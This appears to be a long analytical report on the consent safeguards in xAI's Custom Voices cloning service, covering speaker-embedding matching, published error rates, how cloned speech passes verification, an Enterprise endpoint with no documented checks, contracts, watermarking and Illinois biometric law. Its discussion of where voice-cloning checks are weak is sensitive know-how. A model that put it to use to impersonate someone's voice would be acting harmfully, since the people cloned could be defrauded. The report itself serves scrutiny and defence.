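After a user passes the passphrase check, xAI's system has a few seconds of audio in which a person or a program speaks the right words. The clone will come from a different and usually much longer recording, so the speaker match has to check whether both recordings have the same voice. Software can do this quite reliably when both contain ordinary human speech, but much less reliably when one is synthetic. Even a perfect match would not show who the speaker is.

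### From speech to an embedding

Software that compares speakers usually starts by cutting the sound wave into overlapping slices of about a fortieth of a second and measuring the energy in different frequency bands of each slice. A three-second recording typically gives about 300 slices, with 80 measurements each. A neural network then processes the measurements layer by layer. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (2025) uses a 24-layer network that learned general patterns of speech from 4.5 million hours of audio in 143 languages.

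At this point the network still has separate numbers for every slice, so a two-minute recording produces forty times as many as a three-second one. To compare the two recordings, the software must reduce both to the same size. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge* with weighted averages, first over the layers and then over time. During training, the network learns to give more weight to the layers and moments that reveal most about the speaker. The result is a speaker embedding, which is the same size for every recording.

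Developers train such a system on recordings of thousands of people until it can tell them apart. Training moves the embeddings of one person's recordings closer together and those of different people further apart. *ReDimNet2+* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) used about 8,675 hours of speech from 63,934 people. A network trained on this many voices can also compute useful embeddings for people who weren't in its training data, which a cloning service needs because nearly all its customers are new to the system.

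### Comparing two embeddings

A common method treats each embedding as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction. The measure is called cosine similarity, and Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Kinship Verification Using Voice*, give the usual formula:

s(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ · e₂) ÷ (‖e₁‖ × ‖e₂‖)

The top is the dot product, which multiplies each number in one embedding by the number in the same position in the other and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

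Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the passphrase recording gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the reference recording gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both arrows have length 1, so the score is their dot product, 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. If the reference recording had given (0, 0.6, 0.8) instead, the score would have been 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36. If the threshold were 0.7, the software would accept the first pair and refuse the second.

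A score means little unless we know which model produced it. In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, Kato (2026) compared several models on recordings of Japanese voice actors and found that some expressed the differences between speakers in a far narrower range of scores than others. A threshold that suits one model could therefore accept almost any speaker on another.

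xAI states that it compares speaker embeddings, and its announcement labels the step "Speaker Similarity", but it does not name the scoring method. It may use cosine similarity or something more elaborate. One alternative, probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, takes into account how much one person's recordings normally vary. In Kato's tests, switching one common model from cosine similarity to this method cut its equal error rate from 15.7 to 10.9 per cent. Knowing that xAI uses embeddings therefore says little about how accurate its speaker match is.

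*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues against treating an embedding as a fingerprint, because one person's recordings give a range of embeddings and different people's ranges can overlap. What somebody says, the microphone and the model all affect the embedding. A high score is evidence that two recordings have the same speaker, and that evidence is stronger when different speakers rarely score as high.

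### What the threshold trades off

The scores of matching and non-matching pairs overlap, so any threshold will accept some wrong speakers or refuse some honest users. Raising the threshold refuses more wrong speakers but also more honest users.

Suppose 10,000 honest users and 500 people with the wrong voice try to make a clone (all figures here are invented). At one threshold, the false rejection rate is 2 per cent and the false acceptance rate is 1 per cent, so the system turns away 200 honest users and admits 5 wrong speakers. At a stricter threshold, the rates are 6 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so it turns away 600 honest users and admits 0.5 wrong speakers on average.

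The stricter setting causes 400 extra refusals and prevents 4.5 wrongful clones, or about 89 refusals for each clone prevented. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a wrongful clone does compared with a refusal. The looser setting is better if a clone does ten times as much harm, and the stricter one is slightly better if it does 100 times as much. The number of impostors also matters. With 50 instead of 500, there would be about 890 extra refusals for each wrongful clone prevented.

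Verification refuses some honest users more often than others. Someone who is hoarse today can try again next week, but someone whose voice varies a lot between recordings may fail repeatedly.

### How often current systems confuse two people

Researchers mostly test speaker verification on VoxCeleb1, a collection of more than 100,000 clips from YouTube videos of 1,251 celebrities. A test pairs up clips, some from the same person and some from different people, and counts the errors. The three standard lists of pairs are called original, extended and hard. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports that the equal error rate on the original list fell from 8.8 per cent with an older statistical method to 0.8 per cent with ECAPA-TDNN, a neural network that many researchers still use as a standard.

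Newer systems do even better. The table lists the best speaker-verification system from Peng and colleagues and several that Borodin and colleagues compared, including their own, ReDimNet2+.

| System | Original | Extended | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system of Peng and colleagues | 0.23% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| ReDimNet2, full recordings | 0.29% | 0.52% | 0.99% |
| ReDimNet2+, 4-second clips | 0.35% | 0.52% | 1.06% |
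| CAM++, 4-second clips | 0.79% | 0.93% | 1.82% |
| ReDimNet2, 4-second clips | 1.60% | 1.73% | 3.04% |

At an error rate of 0.35 per cent, a system accepts about one in 285 pairs of different speakers. Borodin and colleagues have released their trained model, so a company of xAI's size should be able to reach similar accuracy easily. If xAI has done so, a user who reads the passphrase in his own voice and submits a recording of a random stranger will nearly always fail the check.

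That is a strong result, and it covers the case that worries many people, where someone has only a clip of a celebrity. But it is still above the zero that xAI's wording implies, and the recordings in Custom Voices differ from the benchmark's in several ways.

### Short clips, noise and a change of microphone

A passphrase lasts two or three seconds, which is close to the length at which accuracy starts to fall quickly. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), a standard system's equal error rate rose from 2.39 per cent on three-second clips to 18.44 per cent on one-second clips. The paper's own method reduced the one-second rate to 8.33 per cent.

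The ReDimNet2 rows in the table show the same pattern, with error rates roughly three to six times as high on four-second clips as on full recordings. Borodin and colleagues caution that the two sets of results come from different test procedures, so clip length may not explain the whole gap. Custom Voices also has an advantage over such tests because only the passphrase recording has to be short. The reference recording can last two minutes, which should make its embedding more stable.

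xAI could lengthen the passphrase. Twelve words would give the speaker match about twice as much speech and take the user a few seconds more. More honest readings would then fail the passphrase check, however: about one in twenty instead of one in eighty, if the software gets 97 per cent of words right and the system tolerates one wrong word.

Noise and compression also cause errors. Borodin and colleagues made 26 degraded versions of the VoxCeleb1 clips by adding noise, filtering out frequencies and applying the kinds of compression that phones use. Their starting model had an equal error rate of 7.21 per cent on the mixture. Their own version, trained on similarly degraded speech, had a rate of 1.99 per cent, compared with 0.82 per cent on the undamaged clips. Peng and colleagues found a larger difference between test sets. Their best system had a rate of 0.23 per cent on the original VoxCeleb1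 list and about 2.5 per cent on the human speech in *SpoofCeleb* (2024), which also comes from VoxCeleb1. The way researchers build a test can therefore change the error rate greatly, even when the recordings come from the same source.

When a customer records both clips in a browser, the microphone, the room and the state of the speaker's voice are normally the same, which makes it easier to match a genuine customer's clips. An uploaded reference recording may come from a studio session two years earlier. Kato measured the effect of such differences using software that had to identify the right speaker among 497 voice actors. It picked the wrong actor 2.6 per cent of the time when other clips from the same source recording were available for comparison, and 13.0 per cent when they were not. Choosing among hundreds of people is harder than xAI's comparison of two clips, so these percentages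 do not apply to xAI's check, but differences between recordings probably make its matching less accurate too.

The upload option may therefore have made the speaker match harder to tune. If xAI kept a threshold that worked for live recordings, more customers with old recordings will fail, but lowering it would let more wrong speakers pass. xAI may have avoided some of this problem by setting separate thresholds for uploads and live recordings.

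### Performed voices

xAI tells customers to record the kind of speech they want back. A narrator will therefore perform the reference recording and then read the passphrase in a flat voice, and the speaker match has to recognise that the same person did both.

Current systems are poor at verifying speakers who greatly alter their voices in a performance. Kato cites an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues in which ten female voice actors performed the same text in the voices of five different characters. The equal error rate was 2.60 per cent when both clips were in the same style and 25.10 per cent when the styles differed. *Speech After Gender* (2024) tested two popular systems on people who deliberately change the sound of their voice and measured equal error rates of 21.5 and 29.0 per cent, though both systems had scored below 1 per cent on VoxCeleb1. The paper attributes the errors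 to the systems treating a person's vocal texture as constant.

Most customers will sound like themselves when they read a support script, so they should have little trouble passing the check. But an actor at the game studio in xAI's announcement may well fail after recording a growling monster and then reading the six-noun passphrase in a normal voice, even though the actor is present, has agreed and owns the voice. If xAI wants to serve such customers, it has to lower the threshold for a match or ask actors to read the passphrase in character.

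### Relatives and other similar voices

The benchmarks mostly pair unrelated people. S5 Labs expected the remaining abusers to include family members, who have access to the victim and may sound like them.

Mishra and Kinnunen tested three models on recordings of public figures and their relatives. The best model's equal error rate rose from 5.26 per cent when the wrong speaker was unrelated to 9.83 per cent when the wrong speaker was a close relative. Siblings of the same sex were the hardest to tell apart. The rate for unrelated people is much higher than on VoxCeleb1, perhaps because the recordings come from different periods of the speakers' lives. The increase for relatives is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

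The study's overall equal error rate was 5.41 per cent, hardly above the figure for strangers, because only 3.4 per cent of the different-speaker pairs were relatives. If xAI published one false acceptance rate, it would probably be a similar average. Someone worried about a brother misusing their voice would need a separate rate for brothers.

Older work found the same pattern in more extreme cases. *Audio-Visual Kinship Verification* (2019) reviews a study of identical twins in which the equal error rate on short clips was 10.5 per cent for twins and 2.8 per cent for all speakers. *Voice Biometrics Security* (2019) used a statistical model to predict false acceptance rates when the impostor is the person in a crowd who sounds most like the target. For a crowd of 100,000, it predicted rates of up to 98 per cent. The systems it modelled are obsolete and the prediction went well beyond the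 data, so the figure should not be taken as current. Still, a false acceptance rate for random strangers does not apply to someone whose voice is very close to the victim's.

### How often cloned speech passes as the real speaker

All the rates so far are for people speaking in their own voices, whom researchers call "zero-effort impostors" because they do nothing to sound like the target. Voice clones are built to sound like the target, and speaker-verification systems accept them far more often.

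*SASV Challenge 2022* (2022), the plan for a research competition, reported that one speaker verification system had an equal error rate of 0.83 per cent against human impostors and 29.3 per cent against synthetic and converted speech. Two years later, *SpoofCeleb* tested a conventional system against 23 speech generators. Most produced equal error rates above 20 per cent, and one reached 65 per cent. A rate above 50 per cent means the fakes tended to score higher than genuine recordings of the speaker.

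Two studies from 2026 measured the share of cloned recordings that a system accepts at a given threshold, which is closer to what xAI would need to know. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* cloned 50 Mandarin speakers with three systems and compared the clones with the real speakers. Kato did the same for Japanese voice actors, using both a general model and one trained on voice actors. The ranges in the table cover all three cloning systems in the Mandarin study and, for Kato, the two best-performing systems tested on 120 actors.

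| Speaker-verification model | Threshold | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General model, Mandarin speakers | 0.01% false acceptance of human speakers | 43–83% |
| General model, Japanese voice actors | about 1% false acceptance of human speakers | 6–14% |
| Voice-actor model, Japanese voice actors | about 1% false acceptance of human speakers | 35–57% |
| General model, Japanese voice actors | equal error rate | 51–68% |
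| Voice-actor model, Japanese voice actors | equal error rate | 68–82% |

The rates vary widely, and both studies have features that could inflate them. The clones in the Mandarin study were trained on 20 minutes of each person's speech, more than most private people have online. Kato's clones were trained on some of the same recordings that represented the actors in the comparison. The table's figures therefore shouldn't be applied to xAI. But even the lowest, 6 per cent, is six times the rate at which the same system accepted human strangers.

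In Kato's study, the model that was better at recognising the actors also accepted more clones of them. This makes sense because a good clone contains many of the features that distinguish the speaker, and a better model is better at finding them. Kato counts these acceptances as successes, since the aim was to identify actors whose voices somebody had cloned without permission, but in xAI's speaker match they would be failures. Using a more accurate speaker model could therefore make xAI's check better at rejecting other people but more likely to accept clones.

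Raising the threshold would stop more clones, but a threshold high enough to reject most of them would also reject many real people. In the Mandarin study, genuine pairs typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8, while the clones averaged between 0.56 and 0.68, depending on the cloning system.

Human experts also have trouble. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, gave genuine and cloned recordings of four Czech public figures to a forensic voice examiner, who compares recordings for criminal cases. The examiner's software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recordings are if they come from one speaker than if they come from two, so a ratio above 1 favours one speaker. The genuine recordings had ratios from 3.1 to 388. All four clones from an older open-source system fell below 1, but two of the four made with ElevenLabs in 2024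 had ratios of 14.9 and 32.7, within the genuine range. The examiner did not flag either as synthetic, despite knowing that some of the recordings were.

With one examiner and four speakers, this study is too small to estimate how often the failure occurs, but it does explain why. A likelihood ratio is used to assess whether two recordings have the same speaker, and a separate test is needed to determine whether a human produced them. xAI's speaker match has the same limit, so catching a synthetic passphrase recording would depend on spoofing detection, which xAI may or may not have.

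### The same speaker is not a known person

Even a speaker match that never made a mistake would show only that the same person speaks in both recordings, not who that person is.

A forensic examiner starts with a recording whose speaker is already known. If an anonymous threat matches a recording that police made of a suspect, the match connects the threat to a name. xAI's system compares two recordings from the same customer and has no independent information about either. A match connects the recordings to each other, but it doesn't show that the speaker is the account holder or has the name the customer gives.

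It is often harmless for the speaker and the account holder to be different people. A producer might open the account, and a narrator might come to the office to make both recordings, which would pass both checks. A rule that only the account holder's voice may be cloned would interfere with ordinary business.

But the narrator would still pass the speaker match if she had sold the exclusive rights to her voice to another publisher, even though she might then have no right to make the clone. That depends on her contract, and no analysis of the audio could show what the contract says.

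A clone can also sound like somebody who never took part. Kato compared recordings of 65 freelance actors with about 1,100 other actors. With the general model at its equal error threshold, 48.9 per cent of the freelancers' genuine clips matched at least one of the others. With the model trained on voice actors, the figure fell to 17.5 per cent. Voice actors sound unusually alike, and a comparison with 1,100 people gives many chances for an accidental match. Still, an actor who naturally sounds like a famous colleague could honestly pass both of xAI's checks and end up with a clone that many listeners take for the colleague, even though nobody cloned the colleague's voice.

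### What the passphrase adds to the match

xAI has a good reply to the complaint about names. It does not need to know what a person is called in order to protect that person's voice. If somebody is at the microphone and reads the passphrase, and the reference recording has the same speaker, then the clone is of the person at the microphone. The podcaster from Ohio can stay anonymous, and a stranger with her episodes still can't clone her, because the stranger's reading would be in the wrong voice. Collecting less personal information is also an advantage in itself.

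The argument is valid, but it depends entirely on the claim that a person was at the microphone. The speaker match applies whatever the passphrase recording establishes about its speaker to the reference recording, so it doesn't help if the passphrase recording establishes nothing.

Some invented figures illustrate the dependence. If 1,000 impostors read the passphrase in their own voices and the speaker match accepts 1 per cent of them, ten get through. If 1,000 attempts instead use a synthetic recording of the passphrase and the speaker match accepts half, 500 get through without spoofing detection. Adding a detector that misses 5 per cent of the fakes reduces that to 25, if the two systems make their mistakes independently. They may not, since a more convincing clone could be more likely to fool both.

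If xAI then bought a better speaker model that accepted only 0.5 per cent of human impostors, it would stop five more of them and perhaps none of the synthetic attempts. Money spent on the detector would probably do more good. If the first step wrongly indicates that someone was present, even an excellent speaker match can't correct the error.

The speaker match also cannot correct a mistake about consent. If the office manager tricks a colleague into reading the phrase, the match correctly finds the same speaker in both recordings, and the clone goes ahead.

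### What an independent reference would add and cost

A service could check whose voice it is by comparing it with a recording that did not come from the customer. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026), which deals with the authorised use of voice cloning, assumes that each user has already supplied verified genuine speech. Its software averages the embeddings of those samples and compares new audio with the average. This identifies the speaker reliably only if the samples were verified correctly, so someone has to check them carefully at least once.

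xAI could get such a sample through an identity check. Checking a passport would not be enough, since a passport contains no voice. It would establish who holds the account and leave the voice as anonymous as before. To link the two, the customer would have to speak during the check, for instance on a live video call in which staff or software compare the speaker's face with the photograph in the passport. xAI could then match the reference recording against speech from a person whose name it knows.

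This would catch some of the abuse that the current checks miss. The office manager would have to speak in the identity check, and the manager's voice would not match the colleague's recording. An impostor with a synthetic passphrase would also need to fake a face or a document, which is possible but harder. Anyone who still made a fraudulent clone would have left a name, or at least a forged document, for the police to investigate.

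This would burden the honest producer, whose voice does not match the narrator's either. xAI would have to let the narrator go through the identity check separately, so every freelancer who spends an hour recording a support line would need to show a passport to a company where they have no account. People without suitable documents could not take part. Each check would also cost money and add time to a product that promises a finished voice in under two minutes.

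Storing identity documents would also be a problem, because xAI would hold them alongside recordings from which anyone could make a good clone of the people named in them. That collection would be very valuable to a thief. The company could delete the documents after checking them, but it would then lose part of their value as evidence. A database linking voices to names also wouldn't make it easier to offer the feature in Illinois, where, in Franzen's view, rules on biometrics already prevent xAI from offering it.

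A less burdensome plan would be to ask for identification only when a submitted voice resembles a well-known person's. Kato's results suggest that this would flag many innocent people, especially if the list of protected voices were long, and that a stricter threshold would miss many real clones. Kato recommends that any such system be able to leave doubtful cases to a human reviewer. At xAI, the reviewer could ask for proof of identity or permission in those cases, and most customers would never have to provide either.

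## Does every cloned voice go through both checks?

xAI's two existing checks, like any identity check, protect people only if every route to a cloned voice includes them. xAI states in its launch announcement that "every custom voice" goes through the two-stage verification. Its other documents support this for voices made in the console, but not for the Enterprise create endpoint, where a customer has to send only an audio file.

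| Route | Who can use it | Passphrase check | Speaker match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live recording in the console | Any customer in the US outside Illinois | Described | Described |
| Uploaded recording in the console | Any customer in the US outside Illinois | Described | Described |
| Enterprise create endpoint | Enterprise customers in the US outside Illinois | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Uploading a recording in the console

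In August 2026, xAI invited customers on its product page to "Upload a short recording or record directly in your web browser". On the same page, it displayed a passphrase and stated that the recording must match it. Uploaded files therefore seem to go through the same two checks as live recordings, though xAI has not described the upload process in more detail.

The announcement's sentence about pre-existing recordings, taken literally, is therefore false for this route. Only the narrower promise, that someone with the same voice must also read the passphrase, could still be true.

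The speaker match matters more when customers can upload recordings. When they could only record live, someone with just an old recording of another person had to replay it, which could reduce the sound quality. In the Consumer Reports test of Resemble AI, replayed audio was accepted but produced an unconvincing clone. An uploaded file keeps its original quality and doesn't show who chose it or why, so the speaker match has to distinguish a customer's own studio recording from an interview with someone else.

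Honest customers gain a lot from the option. A narrator can use professional recordings, and someone whose illness has begun to affect their speech can use a recording from before it did. But the person who is ill still has to read the passphrase in their present voice, which may have changed too much to match the old recording.

### The Enterprise create endpoint

According to xAI's documentation of 15 October 2026, a customer's program creates a voice by sending an audio file to the endpoint. The program can add labels, such as a name, an accent or a tone, but only the file is required. The system returns a code for the new voice, which the program can use immediately. xAI's *Voice*, a separate technical reference updated on 29 September, also lists the file as the only required field.

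Neither page includes a place for a passphrase recording or a step that gives the customer words to read. The speaker match, as xAI describes it, cannot work without a second recording to compare. xAI also lists the errors a program may get back, including those for audio that is too long, a missing key and a team without an Enterprise contract, but the list has no error for failed verification.

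Instructions for programmers are better evidence than a product page, because a program that omits a required field will not work, so xAI has every reason to list all the required fields. But the instructions might not mention a safeguard that requires nothing from the program. For example, xAI might ask for signed consent forms before it grants access, compare each file with recordings of famous people, or have staff review new voices. It has not published whether it does any of these. xAI documents neither check for this route, but the route may still have safeguards.

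A later product change might explain the mismatch for console uploads, but not for the API, because xAI's launch documentation already described the same endpoint with the same single required field. The announcement covers console recording and leaves the endpoint out, so "every" may refer only to voices recorded in the console. The sentence still misled people. Build Fast with AI told programmers that the API would refuse to clone a celebrity or a colleague from a recording, but xAI documents no check in the API that would do so.

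There are good reasons to allow voice cloning without a passphrase. A hospital with an Enterprise plan could send an old recording of a patient who can no longer speak but has agreed in writing. A game studio might already have contracts with and recordings of twenty actors, and gain little from asking each of them to read a six-noun passphrase. xAI's documents would be consistent if it had written that it verifies every voice made in the console and holds business customers responsible for the rest.

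Customers have to contact xAI to get access to the endpoint, which rejects requests from teams without an Enterprise contract. This probably keeps out most pranksters and many fraudsters, who don't want to deal with a sales department. xAI does not publish what it asks applicants, so outsiders can't tell whether it examines how they will obtain consent or mainly whether they can pay.

Someone other than the Enterprise customer may also choose the recording. Under the terms of 27 October, xAI lets businesses build its services into products they offer to the public. Some users of those products may build further products on top. If a company with an Enterprise plan ran a birthday-message app, members of the public could supply the audio without any contract with xAI. Whether anyone had asked for the speaker's permission would then depend on the app.

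An Enterprise customer could clear up much of the uncertainty by sending a recording of a consenting colleague and seeing whether xAI asked for anything else. That would be ordinary use of the product, although the confidentiality terms might make publishing the answer risky.

### What the customer promises instead

The documented safeguard for business customers is a contract in which they warrant that, to the best of their knowledge, they have every consent needed to submit their material. They are also "solely responsible" for getting consent to submit personal data. If a third party claims that a recording violated their privacy or right of publicity (the right to control commercial use of one's identity), the customer must defend xAI and cover its losses. The general cap on liability does not apply to this duty.

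xAI has softened its wording about consent since the launch. Under the terms of 12 May, customers had to warrant that they had obtained all required consents, whether or not they knew of a problem. Suppose a freelancer gives an advertising agency a recording and deceives it with a forged consent form. The agency has broken its warranty under the May wording, but probably not under the October wording. It would still have to cover xAI's losses if the speaker sued, so the change may make little financial difference.

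The May terms also prohibited impersonating third parties and violating people's right "to control the use of their name, likeness, image, and voice". The October terms contain neither phrase and rely more on xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which bans fraud and violations of privacy and publicity rights. The policy also bans impersonation, but only when it is deceptive, so it might allow an obvious parody but not a fake call from a chief executive. The October terms themselves forbid customers to misrepresent the output as human-generated, so a company that tells callers its cloned voice is a live person breaks the contract even if the speaker agreed to the clone.

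A contract can cover matters that audio analysis cannot settle, such as whether an actor agreed to appear in political advertisements. It also gives an established company a strong reason to keep proper consent forms, since a mistake could cost it far more than its fees. But it is only about as effective against someone who plans to commit fraud and disappear as the tick-boxes that Consumer Reports criticised at four other cloning companies.

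The contract gives little direct help to a person whose voice a customer cloned without permission. Its rights and benefits belong only to xAI, the customer and certain affiliated companies, so that person can't sue for breach and would have to rely on the law of their state. xAI can monitor use, block requests and suspend an account. If it suspects a breach, it can also make reasonable requests for the customer's records, which could include consent forms. The terms do not require xAI to inspect those forms before it makes the clone.

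### Who controls a voice once it exists

A finished voice belongs to the team that made it. xAI's *Team Management* (2026) distinguishes administrators, who can manage a team's billing and membership, from ordinary members, who can't. The guide dates from February, before Custom Voices existed, so it doesn't cover voice permissions. None of xAI's pages describes a role for the speaker. A narrator who records her voice at a producer's office has no access to her clone unless the producer adds her to the team.

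Programs reach the voice through an API key, a secret code that works like a password. xAI lets a program with a suitable key generate speech in the voice, download the original reference recording or delete the voice. Access to the recording matters as much as access to the clone, because anyone who has the recording could use it to clone the voice on another service.

xAI's *Using Management API* explains that a team can restrict a key to particular models or functions, but its examples are for chat and images. Customers can request the full list of permissions, which may include one for voices. xAI does not describe a way to limit a voice to one purpose, so if an employee records her voice for the support line, a colleague in marketing may be able to use it in an advertisement without asking her.

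xAI also keeps audit logs of changes to a team's settings, keys and membership, and of other administrative actions. It doesn't mention a log of what each cloned voice has said. A company that wants to be able to answer a speaker's complaint should keep its own.

xAI lets customers edit a cloned voice's name and description but not its audio. To change the recording, they have to delete the voice and create a new one. This prevents anyone from passing the checks with their own recording and later replacing it with someone else's.

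The default limit of 30 voices per team offers much less protection. A team that reaches it can delete a voice to make room for another or ask xAI for a higher limit. The limit therefore restricts how many clones a team holds at once, but not how many people it clones over a year. It also doesn't hinder a fraudster who needs only one particular voice.

Social Media Today asked at launch what would happen to recordings after an employee left. Suppose the woman who recorded the support line's voice resigns, and an administrator removes her from the team. Nothing in xAI's documentation suggests that her voice stops working. Any API keys she created also stay with the team, so programs that use them can keep running. (If she kept a copy of a key, the team should delete it, or she may still have access to her former colleagues' voices.)

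A former employee can ask her old employer to delete the clone of her voice, but xAI gives her no way to delete it herself. If she writes to xAI, it will forward her request to the employer, according to its *Data Processing Addendum* (2026). Unless the employer authorises a fuller reply, xAI will tell her only that it processes data on the customer's behalf and that she should contact the customer. A state privacy law may give her a right to deletion, but she would have to pursue it with her former employer.

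An employer that deletes the voice still owns the audio it has generated and may have its own copy of the reference recording. To rebuild the clone in the console, the employer would need the employee to read another passphrase, which gives her some control over a second clone even after she leaves. With the Enterprise create endpoint, as xAI documents it, the employer could rebuild the clone without her. An employee who wants a dependable right to withdraw should agree on permitted uses and a deletion date with her employer before she records anything.

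### Whether the audio carries a watermark

A watermark is a pattern in the sound that software can detect but listeners can't hear. Provenance metadata is information stored alongside the sound in a file, such as which company's software made the recording. Either could help investigators connect a fake recording to xAI, but when someone plays the recording over the phone, the metadata is lost and only a watermark could survive.

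xAI does not say whether speech from Custom Voices has either. The technical reference lists what the text-to-speech software returns: the audio, its format, its duration and, on request, the timing of each character. xAI's *Voice Overview*, updated on 22 October, covers security and privacy without mentioning watermarks. The *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids customers to strip out "embedded provenance metadata or watermarks", which suggests that some of xAI's products include them, but it covers all those products and they may be in images only. A watermark needs no entry in the technical reference, so the silence is weak evidence that there isn't one.

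California law gives a better reason to expect one. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that since 2 August large providers have had to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio made with their AI. They must also offer users a visible or audible label and provide a free public detection tool. The rules apply to generative AI services that are publicly accessible in California and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. The statute, reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, requires the optional label to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible.

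Grok as a whole probably has more than a million users, but xAI could argue that its voice interface is a separate service with fewer users. If the law covers Custom Voices, its audio should now carry a hidden disclosure, which anyone with a sample could check for using xAI's detection tool. This would not help a parent during a frightening phone call, but it could help police afterwards if the parent had recorded the call and the disclosure survived the audio compression.

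A lasting mark would be especially useful because xAI may have no copy of the generated speech, in which case it couldn't search its records for a suspicious recording. Under its October terms, business customers must submit personal data only through a service with zero data retention, which deletes both what the customer sends and what the software produces within an hour. xAI warns that it can't recover the deleted material even for a subpoena. Custom Voices can't delete everything, since xAI has to store at least the voice and makes the reference recording available for download. The company doesn't explain how it reconciles this storage with the zero-retention requirement.

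### The United States without Illinois

xAI gives no reason for limiting Custom Voices to the United States or for excluding Illinois. The restriction to one country is not a general reluctance to sell voice software abroad, because xAI advertises European data storage and compliance with European privacy law for its voice products as a whole.

The most likely reason for leaving out Illinois is the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. This is an inference, though Franzen made a similar guess at launch. The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the face, hand or eye, but does not define "voiceprint". Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it, and get a written release, which the person can sign electronically. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data,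 may not disclose it without consent except in a few situations, and may not sell or profit from it.

People can sue a company that breaks these rules and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, even if they lost no money. Since 2024, a person can generally recover only once for repeated collection by the same method. If a hypothetical 10,000 people in Illinois used Custom Voices without signing a proper release, xAI could still face claims of $10 million to $50 million.

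The speaker match may itself fall under the Act, because the speaker embeddings it compares are close to what "voiceprint" ordinarily means. xAI could reply that it only compares two anonymous recordings and never identifies anybody. Other companies take the risk seriously. LiveKit's *Privacy Policy*, which covers another voice-cloning service, allows for "biometric identifiers or biometric information" derived from customers' samples. SpatialReal, which makes AI avatars, warns that even audio it only transcribes may count as a biometric identifier under the Illinois Act. Companies tend to write such notices cautiously, so the notices reflect lawyers' concerns and don't show how a court would rule.

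xAI could ask each customer to sign a release before recording, but this would not solve the whole problem. Suppose a man uploads a recording of a neighbour who knows nothing about it. To discover that the voices differ, the software first has to compute an embedding of her voice, and she has signed nothing. If an embedding is a voiceprint, the check that protects her from cloning may violate her rights under the Act.

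Two details suggest that xAI's concerns about Illinois go beyond the speaker match. xAI also excludes Illinois from the Enterprise create endpoint, where it documents no speaker match. And it sells transcription software that can tell speakers apart within a recording, which is often done with embeddings, but xAI's technical reference lists no Illinois exclusion for that feature. xAI's lawyers may be more worried about the clone, which has to capture what makes a voice recognisable. The Act bans profiting from biometric identifiers even with consent, so a signed release might not be enough if a court treated the clone as a biometric identifier.

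Like Illinois, Texas and Washington have biometric consent rules that might cover voice recordings, according to a note about ElevenLabs by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. xAI offers Custom Voices in both states. It may treat Illinois differently because individuals there can sue for fixed sums, while Texas leaves enforcement of its biometric law to the attorney general.

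xAI does not specify whether the limit depends on where the customer is or where the speaker is. If only the customer's location counts, a company in Indiana could still clone the voice of somebody in Chicago, and a fraudster in Ohio could still use a clone to phone her parents. The exclusion would then do more to protect xAI from lawsuits than to protect people in Illinois from being cloned.

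## How other services check consent, and whether one company's check matters

Someone xAI turns away can take the same recording to another company, as can someone xAI doesn't serve, such as a customer in Illinois or Europe. Whether this makes xAI's checks pointless depends partly on what other companies require. By late 2026, several required a spoken statement of consent, which xAI does not require.

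### What the large services require

OpenAI asks for two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a sentence declaring that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI making a synthetic model of it. The customer's program uploads this recording and receives a code, which it sends with the second recording, a sample of the voice up to a minute long. The system refuses the request if the speakers don't match. Only "eligible customers" can clone voices from recordings, and they have to go through OpenAI's sales team.

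Google added voice cloning to its Gemini API in September 2026. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that cloning requires a 30-second sample and a spoken consent recording from the voice's owner, and that the system checks that the speakers match before it makes the voice. Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, confirms that customers must supply both recordings but doesn't give the wording of the consent. Google does not offer the feature in Europe, according to *Gemini 3.8* (Loupia, 2026).

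Microsoft has a similar feature called personal voice. The speaker has to give their full name and the name of the company that will use the clone, and say they know what the company will do with their recordings. Microsoft then checks that the same person speaks in this statement and in the voice samples.

The table compares these services with xAI. "Not mentioned" means the company's instructions for creating a voice don't cover the point, though the company may deal with it elsewhere. The ElevenLabs row uses older information than the rest. It combines Consumer Reports' 2025 findings with a 2024 test in 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*, and ElevenLabs may have changed its checks since.

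| Service | Speaker states consent | Phrase is unpredictable | Voices compared | Customer vetted | Well-known voices blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, console | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Enterprise create endpoint | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Needs an Enterprise contract | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Eligible customers only | Not mentioned |
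| Google, Gemini API | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft, personal voice | Yes | No | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ElevenLabs, as tested in 2024–25 | No, the user vouched for it | No phrase | No | No | Some |

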